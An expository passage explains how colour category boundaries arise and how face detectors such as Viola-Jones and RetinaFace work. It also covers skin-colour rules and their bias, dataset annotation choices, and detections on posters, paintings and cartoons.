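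Variation within languages is harder to reconcile with either view. Lindsey and Brown (2009), in *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, sorted 2,367 of the survey's participants by how they named colours and found between three and six recurring patterns. Speakers of one language can follow different patterns, and the same pattern appears in languages from different continents. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colour tiles unnamed and agreed little about most of the others. Yet their combined answers roughly reproduced the colour categories found worldwide. An average boundary between colours can therefore describe a group of annotators even if no individual annotator uses it.

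### Efficient communication

The regularities may arise from the use of colour words to communicate. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, proposed a third view, that good naming systems divide colour space efficiently. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) gives a mathematical version of this idea. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener has to reconstruct the colour from it. More words allow a better reconstruction but make the system more complex. Complexity is the information, in bits, that words carry about colours. An efficient system allows the most accurate reconstruction possible for its level of complexity.

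Eight equally common colours, numbered 1 to 8 along a line, can illustrate the trade-off between complexity and information loss if the listener's average error stands in for the loss. If one word covers all eight colours, the complexity is 0 bits, and a listener who guesses the middle is off by 2 positions on average.

| Categories | Complexity (bits) | Average error (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | 2 |
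| 1–4 and 5–8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–5 and 6–8 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1–6 and 7–8 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
| Odd and even numbers | 1 | 2 |

Sorting the numbers into odd and even categories adds a full bit of complexity without reducing the error, so it is inefficient. But moving the boundary from 4 to 5 leaves the error unchanged and slightly lowers the complexity, so several boundaries can be about equally good.

Real languages come close to the best possible trade-off between accuracy and complexity. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* repeated Zaslavsky and colleagues' analysis of the World Color Survey and found that the languages clustered along the theoretical limit, mostly towards its simpler end. Human eyes may not be necessary for this result. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks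 to play a game in which one signalled a colour to the other, and their codes balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. The effect depended on the networks using discrete symbols, like words, instead of continuous signals. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, added generations of learners to such a game. Communication and learning together produced efficient, human-like systems more clearly than either did alone.

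Evidence from animals also counts against a fixed set of boundaries in the visual system. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested four macaques, whose colour vision closely resembles that of humans, on a matching task with 64 colours. The monkeys saw one colour and, after a short delay, tried to pick it out of four options. If they had colour categories, their mistakes should have leaned towards the category centres. Over 209,456 trials the animals shared two such biases, towards peach and teal, but uneven spacing in the colour space used for the test explained these better than categories did. One monkey had a category that the others lacked, for pea green. Data from English speakers, by contrast, indicated four or five shared categories, and the researchers infer that people need language or some other cognitive mechanism to agree on theirs.

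*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* cites the usual counterexample, that babies who cannot yet speak pay more attention to colour changes that cross a category border. Garside and colleagues answer that these infants were at least several months old and had already had plenty of contact with their parents' culture. Evidence from four monkeys and a set of rather pale colours cannot settle the question, but a universal boundary built into the eye now looks unlikely.

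### Constrained but not settled

The evidence indicates that colour boundaries are constrained. People put them in some places far more often than in others, and a system that grouped red with green but not with orange would be rare and inefficient. But the constraints don't settle exactly where a boundary goes. They leave a range, and a program needs one value within it.

Even a single person's boundary between two colours moves with the range of colours they see. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026) had 20 people strike approaching cubes with a blue or a green sword, whichever better matched the stripe on the cube, at about 55 choices a minute. When the researchers replaced one of the seven hues to make the whole set bluer or greener, the border between blue and green answers moved about half as far as the middle of the set. The border between pink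 and purple shifted similarly. The effect persisted with swords of constant colour and with a set of all-green hues, which contained no border between colour words. The task required fast matching, not naming, so boundaries may be steadier when people have time to choose a word. But annotators who label thousands of images in a row also make quick choices, and the range of colours in a batch could influence their labels.

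A program's purpose can determine where one colour category ends and another begins, even when the general meaning of the colour words does not. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* describes a method that chooses colour categories for identifying objects, such as apples and bananas, from their average colour. The boundaries between the categories depend on which objects the program has to distinguish.

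The cost of mistakes matters too. If a program should answer yes whenever that has the lower expected cost, its threshold on the probability p is

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Suppose one program reads traffic lights and another picks ripe tomatoes, and that for both, the probability p that the target is red or ripe falls linearly from 1 at a hue of 10 degrees to 0 at 30 degrees. If missing a red signal is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop when p exceeds 0.1, which happens at hues below 28 degrees. If shipping an unripe tomato is three times as bad as holding back a ripe one, the sorter should accept only tomatoes with p above 0.75, or hues below 15 degrees. The object from the first example has a hue of 23.3 or 18.4 degrees depending on the lamp, so the car would count it as red under both lamps and the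 sorter under neither.

Engineers can also make the boundary between colours easier to draw by changing the objects the camera sees. The makers of traffic signals choose lamp colours that are far enough apart that any line between them works, and they put red at a known position in the signal. Tomatoes have no such gap between colours because they ripen gradually.

### Colour names in vision-language models

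A *vision-language model* takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. Nobody sets a hue threshold in such a model, so researchers have to find its colour boundaries by asking it to name colours. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested six openly available models in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They showed each model 957 plain squares of colour and asked for an everyday colour name 100 times per square.

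A preliminary experiment tested the models on the 330 chips from the classic naming studies and allowed only one-word answers. On the 111 chips where people agree strongly, the models matched human naming 83 to 100% of the time. Over the full set, agreement fell to between 64 and 83%. The full-set answers were compared with two mathematical models of human naming, each of which assigns one word per chip. Some of the drop may therefore come from chips that people would name differently from each other, where a mismatch isn't clearly an error.

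In the main experiment, all models had 21 colour terms in common, including Berlin and Kay's eleven and others such as teal, peach and tan. Those terms made up 67.7% of all answers. The models differed in how finely they divided colours. GLM4.1V answered "blue" for a wide range of blues that Qwen2.5 split into light blue, blue and dark blue. Finer naming came with less consistency. For 24 colour names, GLM4.1V gave at least one square that name in all 100 trials, whereas Qwen2.5 did so for only two names.

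Two further experiments show that a model's choice of colour word depends on more than the colour itself. When the researchers rendered the 957 colours on three-dimensional objects, the InternVL3 model added words such as "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers for a sofa but only 6.4% for a cube. A model that learned colour words from descriptions of things would be expected to show such a difference, though lighting and shading may also contribute. The researchers also compared versions of InternVL with the same image-processing part but language parts of different sizes. The 21 shared terms made up 73% of answers with the smallest language part (1 billion parameters), 60% with 8 billion and 79% with 14 billion. The language part received the same kind of visual input each time, so the choice of word depends partly on the language part.

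When asked in other languages, the models shared 22 terms in Chinese, 13 in Spanish and only six in French, Japanese and Korean. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the gap to training data dominated by English and Chinese. Their measure exaggerates the gap because it counts a word only if all six models use it, so one model with weak French could remove a word that the other five use regularly. *Vert* is missing from the French list and *grün* from the German one, although green was among the two most frequent colours in both languages. The models tested were also fairly small and date from 2024 and 2025, and larger current ones may name colours differently.

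### Graded categories inside vision models

Igali and Shamoi studied an earlier stage, before the model chooses a word. An *image encoder* is the part of a vision model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers, and two pictures are similar for the encoder if their lists are similar. Igali and Shamoi asked whether an encoder gives similar lists to colours that people place in the same categories to similar degrees.

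The study used the 330 World Color Survey chips, drawn as flat patches and as shaded spheres, and eleven encoders that share a widespread design, the Vision Transformer. The human reference was COLIBRI, which divides colours into 86 overlapping categories. Of these, 81 combine one of nine hues with one of three saturation levels and one of three brightness levels, and the other five are black, white and three greys. A chip's membership in a category such as "pale light green" is the product of its memberships in the hue, the saturation level and the brightness level. If those are 0.8, 0.5 and 1, the chip belongs to the category to a degree of 0.4.

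For every pair of chips, Igali and Shamoi calculated one distance from the encoder's lists and another from the 86 memberships, and then measured how well the two rankings of distances agreed. Agreement could arise simply because both reflect ordinary colour difference. They therefore removed the part that CIELAB distances explain with a partial correlation:

p_Δ = (ρ_mf − ρ_ml ρ_fl) / √((1 − ρ_ml²)(1 − ρ_fl²))

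Here m stands for the encoder, f for the fuzzy human categories and l for CIELAB, and each ρ is the rank correlation between two sets of distances. If all three correlations were 0.6, p_Δ would be (0.6 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.38. If ρ_mf were 0.36 and the other two stayed at 0.6, p_Δ would be zero, because colour difference alone would account for the agreement between the encoder and the human categories.

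When the researchers sorted the chips into hard categories, the encoders hardly differed. Agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.27 to 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the margins of error overlapped. The graded comparison clearly separated two *masked autoencoders*, which developers train to fill in hidden parts of images, from the other nine encoders. Their correlations with the human categories on the shaded spheres were about 0.67, and their p_Δ values were 0.46 and 0.47. The best correlation among the others was 0.58, and the best p_Δ was 0.28. Two models can therefore assign colours to similar categories but differ in how they treat colours near the category boundaries.

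Igali and Shamoi suggest that training to rebuild pixels preserves colour detail. They present this as an association, since the encoders also differed in training data and size, and only 50 of the 86 categories were the main label of any chip. An encoder might also score well merely by keeping RGB values intact, without matching human judgement more closely. COLIBRI calculates its memberships from hue, saturation and intensity, which are simple functions of the RGB values, and the analysis controls for distances in CIELAB but not in hue-saturation-intensity space.

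Results on ordinary photographs fit the earlier point about captions, which usually mention the colour of an object, such as a car, and leave out the colour of the background, such as the road. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output to predict the colour of the main object (using 7,997 images) and the colour of the background. Encoders trained with captions were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on the object than on the background. The difference was 2 points or less for the masked autoencoders.

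### Skin colour as a proxy for a person

Developers have also used skin-like colour as a proxy for the presence of a person. Blood and melanin give human skin a fairly narrow range of hues, and checking a pixel's colour takes very little computation, which made the method attractive on the slow computers of the 1990s. In 1999 Jean-Christophe Terrillon and Shigeru Akamatsu proposed a new colour space, with axes for tint, saturation and lightness, mainly for face detection.

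One widely copied rule for ordinary image files classifies a pixel as skin if R is above 95, G is above 40, B is above 20, the largest and smallest of these values differ by more than 15, R is greater than B, and R is more than 15 above G. The pixel values below are invented, but the answers follow from the rule.

| Surface | Pixel values | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned face | (224, 172, 140) | skin |
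| The same face in half the light | (163, 126, 102) | skin |
| Dark-skinned face | (120, 80, 60) | skin |
| The same face in half the light | (88, 58, 44) | not skin |
| Very pale face in strong sunlight | (255, 244, 230) | not skin |
| Pine board | (205, 165, 120) | skin |
| Any face in a black-and-white photograph | (150, 150, 150) | not skin |

With a minimum of 95 for red, halving the light takes the darker face below the threshold but leaves the lighter face well above it, so a dimly lit room produces false negatives mainly for people with dark skin. Wood, sand, cardboard and many beige fabrics produce false positives, and a person in gloves and a helmet has no visible skin to detect.

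A common remedy is to discard brightness by using only the red and green channels' shares of the total, R/(R + G + B) and G/(R + G + B). For the darker face, these shares are about 0.46 and 0.31 in both lights, so a rule based on them would treat the two readings alike. The remedy doesn't help with the pine board, because its red share is 0.42, the same as the lighter face's, and its green share is 0.34, compared with 0.32 for the face. A range of shares wide enough to allow for different people and lamps will usually include the board.

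Developers can fit the skin-colour range to sample pixels instead of writing it by hand, but the result depends on whose skin the samples show. If nearly all the samples come from light-skinned people, the range may exclude many people with darker skin, and a test on similar photographs would not reveal the problem. The consequences are worse when a program uses skin colour to select areas for a slower, more accurate face detector, because the detector cannot find a face in an area that the colour rule has discarded.

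## How a face detector reaches its answer

A face detector classifies each patch of an image by its arrangement of light and dark, and draws a rectangle, or *box*, around each patch that it classifies as a face. A skin-colour rule, by contrast, classifies each pixel separately, so it cannot distinguish a face from a pine board of the same colour. The detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 uses a few thousand brightness comparisons, while RetinaFace, from 2019, uses a large neural network. In both cases, people decide what counts as a face when they choose and label the training images.

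### Windows and rectangles

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) introduced the method, and the journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), gives the details. The program moves a square window across a greyscale image and decides at each position whether the window contains a face. The smallest window is 24 by 24 pixels. To find larger faces, the program scans the image again with larger windows, increasing the size by a quarter each time. It uses 12 sizes for an image of 384 by 288 pixels. It also adjusts for the contrast within each window to reduce the effect of lighting.

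The tests inside a window are *rectangle features*. The simplest kind adds up the pixel values in one rectangle and subtracts the total for an adjacent rectangle of the same size. Other kinds combine three or four rectangles. In a 24-by-24-pixel window, there are about 160,000 possible features, which differ in kind, position or size.

Most of the candidate features are useless for finding faces, but a few work surprisingly well. The first feature selected in training compares a band across the eyes with a band across the upper cheeks, because the eye region is often darker. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. Darkness around the eyes is correlated with the presence of a face, but a printed face usually has it too.

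### The integral image

Adding up every pixel in every rectangle would take too long, so the program first builds a table called the *integral image*. Each entry is the sum of all pixel values above and to the left of a point, including the point itself:

ii(x, y) = Σ i(x′, y′), over all x′ ≤ x and y′ ≤ y

Here i is the original image. The program fills in the table in one pass by adding the running total of the current row to the entry directly above. The example below is a crude four-by-four face with invented brightness values.

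| Row | Pixel values | Integral image |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 6, 7, 7, 6 | 6, 13, 20, 26 |
| Eyes | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 8, 18, 28, 36 |
| Cheeks | 8, 9, 9, 8 | 16, 35, 54, 70 |
| Mouth | 7, 5, 5, 7 | 23, 47, 71, 94 |

Suppose the program needs the sum of the last three pixels in the cheek row, 9 + 9 + 8 = 26. The entry at the end of that row, 70, covers everything down to the cheeks. Subtracting 36 removes the rows above, and subtracting 16 removes the first column. Both subtractions remove the top of the first column, so the program adds 8 back:

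70 − 36 − 16 + 8 = 26

The same steps for the eyes give 36 − 26 − 8 + 6 = 8, so this feature has a value of 26 − 8 = 18. Summing any rectangle takes four lookups, whatever its size. Two adjacent rectangles share two corners, so the whole feature needs only six lookups.

### Selecting features with AdaBoost

A feature with a threshold is a simple classifier, for example "yes if the cheeks are brighter than the eyes by at least 10". Viola and Jones used AdaBoost to combine many of these weak classifiers. AdaBoost is a learning algorithm that adds one classifier at a time and gives more weight to the examples the previous one got wrong.

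Take ten training windows, five with faces and five without, each with a weight of 0.1. The algorithm tries all features and thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest weighted error, ε. If the best feature misclassifies two windows, ε is 0.2. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of every correctly classified window by

β = ε / (1 − ε) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

The eight correctly classified windows now have a total weight of 8 × 0.025 = 0.2, the same as the two misclassified ones combined. The mistakes therefore make up half of the total weight in the next round, so a feature that makes the same two mistakes will do no better than chance.

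Each feature in the finished classifier has a weight of log(1/β), where β = error / (1 − error). A feature with an error of 0.2 has a weight of 1.39, while one with an error of 0.45 has a weight of 0.20. The classifier detects a face if the features that indicate one carry at least half the total weight. Viola and Jones report errors of 0.1 to 0.3 for features selected early and 0.4 to 0.5 for later ones, which do only slightly better than guessing on the hard examples that remain.

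AdaBoost selects whichever feature best separates the two sets of training windows. Viola and Jones did not program it to look for eyes or cheeks. They recognized these parts afterwards, when they saw where the selected rectangles lay on a typical face.

### The cascade

A classifier with 200 features found 95% of faces in an early test and gave one false positive in 14,084 windows. At that rate, an image with a million windows would contain about 71 false positives. Viola and Jones wrote that practical use requires a rate closer to one in a million.

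The detector is a *cascade*, a series of classifiers in which each stage examines only the windows that all earlier stages have accepted. The first stage uses only two features, and its threshold is set low enough to keep nearly all faces while still rejecting about half of the other windows. Later stages use more features. Because almost every window in a typical image is rejected early, the program calculates an average of only eight features per window, out of 6,060 across all 38 stages.

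If stage i keeps a share d_i of the faces that reach it and a share f_i of the other windows, the whole cascade keeps

D = d_1 × d_2 × … × d_K and F = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_K

Suppose every stage keeps 99% of faces and 30% of other windows, and the image has a million windows.

| Stages | Faces kept | Other windows kept, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 300,000 |
| 5 | 95% | 2,430 |
| 10 | 90% | 6 |
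| 12 | 89% | 0.5 |

After ten stages, about six false positives remain per image. If the image contains one face and only one window fits it, the detector has a 90% chance of finding the face, so only about 13% of its yes answers are right. Adding two more stages cuts the false positives to one in every two images but misses another 2% of faces. In practice, several neighbouring windows fit the same face, and the program merges overlapping detections by averaging their corner positions.

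The stages' rates can be multiplied even if their errors are not independent, because each rate counts only the windows that reach that stage. Keeping the false positive rate at 30% gets harder as the remaining windows become more face-like, so Viola and Jones trained each new stage on the false positives of the stages before it.

The rates are also averages over a particular mix of images. A window of bare wall will almost never pass ten stages, but a window that contains a good drawing of a face may pass them all, because its pattern of light and dark matches a real face's at every test. The rate of six in a million therefore does not describe the risk for a camera that faces a wall of film posters.

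### Training data and results

Viola and Jones trained their final detector on 4,916 faces, which they found in a random crawl of the web and labelled by hand. Their negative examples came from 9,500 images without faces, which contained about 350 million windows. Training took weeks on a single computer of the time.

The test set had 130 images with 507 labelled faces. With the threshold set to give 50 false positives over the whole set, or about 0.4 per image, the detector found 91.4% of the faces. A stricter setting with ten false positives reduced this to 76.1%, and a looser one with 422 raised it only to 94.1%. Other detectors had similar accuracy, but this one processed 15 small images a second on an ordinary desktop computer, about 15 times faster than the system of Rowley, Baluja and Kanade.

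The detector's failures fit the features it relied on. It usually missed faces with covered eyes but found those with a covered mouth. It became unreliable when a head tilted by more than about 15 degrees or turned more than about 45 degrees to the side, and strong backlighting sometimes caused it to fail. A person is still present in all these cases, so each miss is a false negative for a user who wants to detect people.

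### Candidate boxes in RetinaFace

*RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural network that learns its own features. The main part of the network has 152 layers and was first trained on other images to classify objects. Each layer computes weighted sums of the values from the layer before, and training adjusts the weights.

The network turns an image of 640 by 640 pixels into five grids, from a fine one with 160 by 160 points to a coarse one with 10 by 10. Every grid point has a list of 256 numbers that describe the image around it, and three square candidate boxes of slightly different sizes, called *anchors*. The total number of anchors is

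3 × (160² + 80² + 40² + 20² + 10²) = 102,300

The smallest anchors are 16 pixels wide and the largest 406. Three quarters of all anchors belong to the finest grid, which is meant to detect tiny faces. Unlike with the sliding window, pixels outside an anchor can affect its score. Deng and colleagues added modules that take in more of the surrounding image, so the score for a blurred patch can depend on whether there are shoulders below it.

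For each anchor, the network outputs a *face score* between 0 and 1 and four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to fit the face. Ten more numbers give the positions of five *landmarks*, namely the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Another branch predicts the three-dimensional shape of the face.

### The training loss

To train the detector, Deng and colleagues labeled anchors as faces or background by comparing them with the boxes that annotators had drawn. They measured the match by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An anchor with an IoU above 0.5 was a positive example, and one below 0.3 was background. They left the anchors in between out of training.

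Suppose an annotator has drawn a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high. An anchor of the same size, 20 pixels to the right, overlaps the box in 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels the two cover together. Its IoU is therefore 0.67, and it is a positive example. At 50 pixels the IoU is 0.33 and the anchor is not used in training. At 70 pixels the IoU is 0.18 and the anchor is a background example, even though it contains almost a third of the face.

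The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and training changes the weights to reduce it. For one anchor it is

L = L_cls + 0.25 p* L_box + 0.1 p* L_pts + 0.01 p* L_pixel

where p* is 1 for a positive anchor and 0 for background. The first term concerns the face score p. It equals −ln(p) for a positive anchor and −ln(1 − p) for background. A labelled face with a score of 0.9 thus adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. L_box and L_pts measure the errors in the position of the box and the landmarks. Because p* multiplies them, they matter only for labelled faces.

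L_pixel is the training loss for the predicted three-dimensional shape. A program draws that shape as a flat picture, and L_pixel is the average difference between the picture and the photograph's actual pixels. The training photographs came with no depth measurements, so L_pixel does not test whether a head is solid, and a printed portrait could score as well as a living face.

More than 99% of anchors are background, and most of those are easy to classify. Deng and colleagues therefore kept only the background anchors with the largest losses, at least three for each positive anchor. Viola and Jones similarly collected the mistakes of earlier stages.

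Learning the landmarks also improved the boxes, raising *average precision* (AP) from 91.3% to 91.7% on the hardest part of the validation images. AP is a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, and 100% is perfect.

### From scores to a list of faces

Many anchors around one face get high scores, so the program has to remove duplicates. The usual method keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Deng and colleagues used a variant called box voting, with an IoU limit of 0.4, which averages the overlapping boxes, weighted by score, to set the final position. If three boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have left edges at 100, 104 and 96 pixels, the final left edge is at about 100.3 pixels.

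The detector reports only the boxes whose face score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, RetinaFace found about 900 faces in a crowded selfie that reportedly showed 1,151 people, a recall of roughly 78%. Because the detector was trained on an artificial mixture with far more faces and difficult background than ordinary images have, a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such boxes contain faces. A developer has to check on new images how often boxes with a given score contain faces.

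RetinaFace reached an average precision of 91.4% on the hard test images of WIDER FACE, a large collection of labelled photographs. *WIDER FACE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the collection and tested four detectors, including that of Viola and Jones, which all scored below 30% on these images. Accuracy still depends on computing power. A 1-megabyte version of RetinaFace that can run on a phone-class processor scored 78.2% on the hard validation images, while the full 262-megabyte version scored 91.8%.

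### Detectors after RetinaFace

Later detectors have mostly refined this procedure and reduced the computation it needs. SCRFD, a direct successor from the same InsightFace project, appeared in 2021. Its developers searched for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation among the parts of the network, and they trained the detector on more small faces. YOLO5Face, also from 2021, adapts a fast general-purpose object detector and adds the five landmarks. Both still give each candidate box a face score and then remove duplicates.

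The test images have changed even less. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) calls WIDER FACE the "de facto benchmark" and takes its academic detectors from the WIDER FACE leaderboard. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds labels for studying fairness, still describes WIDER FACE as one of the most used benchmarks. Annotators' decisions from 2015 therefore still influence which detectors researchers consider good.

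### Who decides what a face is

The detectors described above learn what a face is from their positive examples, so the choice of examples affects which faces they find. *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books* reports that detectors trained on illustrated faces found 2.5 times as many faces in the test illustrations as Google's general detector did.

For the WIDER FACE dataset, Yang and colleagues used search engines to collect photographs of 60 kinds of event and removed the images that contained no human face. Annotators drew 393,703 boxes around "all the recognizable faces" in the remaining 32,203 images. Each box had to enclose the forehead, chin and cheeks tightly. The annotators also boxed partly hidden faces and estimated how much of each was hidden. They flagged faces about 10 pixels high or smaller, which are very hard to recognize, as "Ignore". Two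 other people checked each annotation.

These published rules don't mention posters, drawings, masks or statues. The events include festivals and demonstrations, where masks and placards with portraits are common, so annotators must have seen some. They presumably decided for themselves whether a portrait on a placard was a recognizable face.

Many of the labelled faces are also barely visible. When Deng and colleagues added landmarks to the training and validation images, they sorted 199,022 faces by how clearly a person could locate the eyes, nose and mouth. People could distinguish 94,095 of these faces (47%) only by context. An annotator who sees a pale blur above a collar infers that it is a face, and training then rewards the network for classifying the blur as a face.

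In *FDDB*, Jain and Learned-Miller were more explicit about doubtful cases. Their dataset has 5,171 faces in 2,845 news photographs. They could not find a satisfactory objective rule for deciding which regions to count as faces, so they combined the judgements of several people. Annotators had to reject a region if they could see neither an eye nor glasses, or if they could not estimate the face's position, size or orientation. A person who looks away from the camera therefore counts as having no face. The rules again do not address posters, drawings, masks or statues.

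Earlier proxies can also influence the labels. The photographs in FDDB came from a collection whose existing face labels depended on an automatic detector. Jain and Learned-Miller discarded those labels because they would have favoured similar detectors. But to speed up the work, they used a skin-colour classifier to suggest the outline of each face, which people then checked and corrected.

Posters appear in the training data even when there is no rule for labelling the faces on them. If an annotator draws a box around a poster's face, RetinaFace's training treats it as a positive example, but if the annotator leaves it out, every anchor on the poster is treated as background. Suppose the network gives an unlabelled poster face a score of 0.95. The loss is −ln(0.05), or 3.0, about 300 times the loss from a patch of wall with a score of 0.01. Since training keeps the background anchors with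 the largest losses, it would almost certainly select this one and push its score down. Training can therefore raise the face score for a poster in one photograph and lower it for the same poster in another, depending on who labelled them.

The rule also affects test scores. For example, in a photograph of four people and a poster, a detector might find three of the people and the poster, and give the poster the third-highest score.

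| Annotators' decision | Precision at each labelled face | AP |
|---|---|---|
| The poster is not a face | 1, 1, 0.75, 0 | 69% |
| The poster is a face | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 80% |

The detector has given the same answers in both cases. The zero stands for the person it missed.

Viola and Jones reported their results on a test set of 130 images containing 507 labelled faces. They found 92.1% of the faces, with 78 false positives. One competing group removed five images with line drawings of faces, which left 125 images and 483 faces, and reported finding 94.8% with the same number of false positives. On the full set, the competing detector's rate would have been 90.3% if it had missed all 24 removed faces and 95.1% if it had found them all, so we can't tell from these figures which detector would have found more.

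*Fine-grained Evaluation on Face Detection in the Wild*, by Yang, Yan and colleagues, still lists the smaller version, with 125 images and 483 faces, in a comparison with its own dataset, MALF, which has 11,931 faces. MALF's annotation rules also require labeling all recognizable faces and exclude the same four cases.

Annotators can record whether an object is real or a depiction if someone asks them to. Open Images, a general collection of labelled photographs from Google, has a flag for this. *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes), Object Segmentations, Visual Relationships*, part of its documentation, defines the flag as marking an object that is a depiction, such as a cartoon or drawing, and "not a real physical instance". A developer who wanted to exclude drawings could use boxes with this flag as negative examples. Statues would still need a separate rule because they are both depictions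 and physical objects.

### Where information about a person could enter

A developer may use a face detector to check whether a living person is in front of the camera. The table lists every input to each step between the scene and the detector's answer.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light | Pixel values |
| Features or network | Pixel values | A score for each window or anchor |
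| Removal of duplicates | Scores and boxes | Fewer boxes |
| Threshold | Scores | A yes or no for each box |
| Training, beforehand | Pixel values and annotators' boxes | Features, weights and thresholds |

After training, a detector's answer depends only on the pixels, and none of these steps receives a separate signal about whether a person is present. The pixels often allow a good guess, because most things that look like faces in ordinary photographs are the faces of people who stood in front of the camera. But if a life-size print and a living person produced identical pixel values, the detector would have to give both the same score, however well it was trained. Metamers, which are different spectra that produce the same three numbers, are indistinguishable for the same reason.

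Real prints usually leave some trace in the image, such as a paper edge, a reflection or a pattern of dots. A network could learn to use these traces, but only if its training labels distinguished printed faces from living ones. The face annotations in WIDER FACE and FDDB don't make this distinction. The annotators worked from collected photographs, so they too had to infer from the pixels whether a person had been there.

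## What face detectors do with posters, drawings and face-like objects

Face detectors sometimes draw a box where there is no person. The box may contain a photograph of a face on a poster or phone screen, a drawn or painted face, or an object that only resembles a face, such as an electrical socket with holes where the eyes and mouth would be. Psychologists call it *face pareidolia* when people see a face in an object or texture that neither contains nor depicts one. Detectors respond to photographs, drawings and face-like objects at very different rates, and a box that one user wants can be an error for another.

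### When a box is an error

A face detector can help a photo album tag the people in its owner's pictures, a door lock open for residents, and a car warn its driver about people on the road.

| What the camera sees | Tagging photos | Unlocking a door | Warning a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a face on a poster or screen | Usually correct, since the picture shows that person | Error, and a dangerous one if the photograph shows a resident | Error |
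| Drawn or cartoon face | Depends on whether the owner wants drawings tagged | Error, but unlikely to open the door | Error |
| Object that resembles a face | Error | Error, but unlikely to open the door | Error |

For the album, the target property is whether a picture shows a certain person, so a snapshot of a living room with that person's framed portrait on the wall counts. If the same pictures were used to count the guests at a party, detecting the face in the portrait would be a false positive.

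The lock and the car should both respond only to living people, so every box in the last two columns is a false positive. A lock normally passes the detected face to a second program, which compares it with the stored faces of residents. A socket will almost certainly fail that comparison, but a printed photograph of a resident may pass. In the car, any box can trigger a warning, and a driver who gets a needless one at every bus shelter may start to ignore them all. Cameras that enforce traffic rules can make the same error. One in Ningbo, China, recorded a face in a bus advertisement as a jaywalker.

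### Printed photographs

Published detection rates for clear, modern posters are hard to find. The true rates are probably high, because a sharp poster reproduces the arrangement of light and dark that detectors respond to.

The closest large test uses much poorer prints. For *Archival Faces*, Vaško, Herout and Hradiš (2025) collected 2,206 pictures from scanned Czech newspapers and books, most of them more than 60 years old, and labelled about 11,000 faces. They ran publicly available detectors on the pictures. The best, a version of YOLO5Face, scored 24%, and RetinaFace scored 20%.

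Those scores understate how well the detectors found faces. Each score averages AP over ten minimum levels of overlap (IoU) between the detector's box and the annotator's, from 0.5 to 0.95. A box shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has an IoU of 0.67, so it counts as correct at only four of the ten levels. YOLO5Face scored 52% and RetinaFace 46% when the minimum was 0.5, but they scored 19% and 12% when it was 0.75. In many cases the detectors had apparently found the face but placed the box differently from the annotators.

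The choice of pictures also lowered the scores. Vaško and colleagues favoured pictures in which an earlier detector had given its boxes low confidence scores, so their collection has more hard cases than a random sample of old newspapers would. Coarse printing, fading and low resolution can remove the pattern that a detector needs, but the results don't show how often a detector would find the face on a new poster at a bus stop.

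### Paintings and cartoons

Realistic paintings come closer to a clear photograph, and detectors find most of the faces in them. *ArtFacePoints* (2022), a study of how to locate eyes, noses and mouths in art, reports that dlib, a widely used open-source program, found the face in 38 of 40 paintings (95%) and 34 of 40 art prints (85%). Samples this small leave wide margins of error, roughly 83 to 99% for the paintings and 71 to 93% for the prints. Finding faces was easier for dlib than accurately placing 68 points on them, and where it did find a face, its average error in placing the points was about twice as large for the prints as for the paintings.

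Other tests on art are smaller or measure something else. *Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025) compared five face-detection programs on nine artworks, enough to choose a tool for one project but too few to estimate a rate. *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024) reports an average precision of 56% for a detector prompted with the word "person" to find whole people in artworks. This result does not apply to face detection, because a painted figure can count as a person even if the face is turned away.

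Cartoon faces differ more from photographs, and detectors find fewer of them. *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films* (Bamman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measures how long each character is visible, which requires finding the characters on screen. The researchers took 25 frames from each of 100 animated films and drew boxes around 3,700 faces. RetinaFace, trained only on the photographs in WIDER FACE, reached an average precision of 32% on these frames. Three other detectors with the same training scored between 37% and 41%. An earlier study of live-action films had reported 87%.

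The 32% covers all the films' characters, including talking animals, cars and monsters as well as people. A detector trained on photographs would probably do better on the heroine of *Frozen* than on a car with eyes in its windscreen, but the overall score combines the two.

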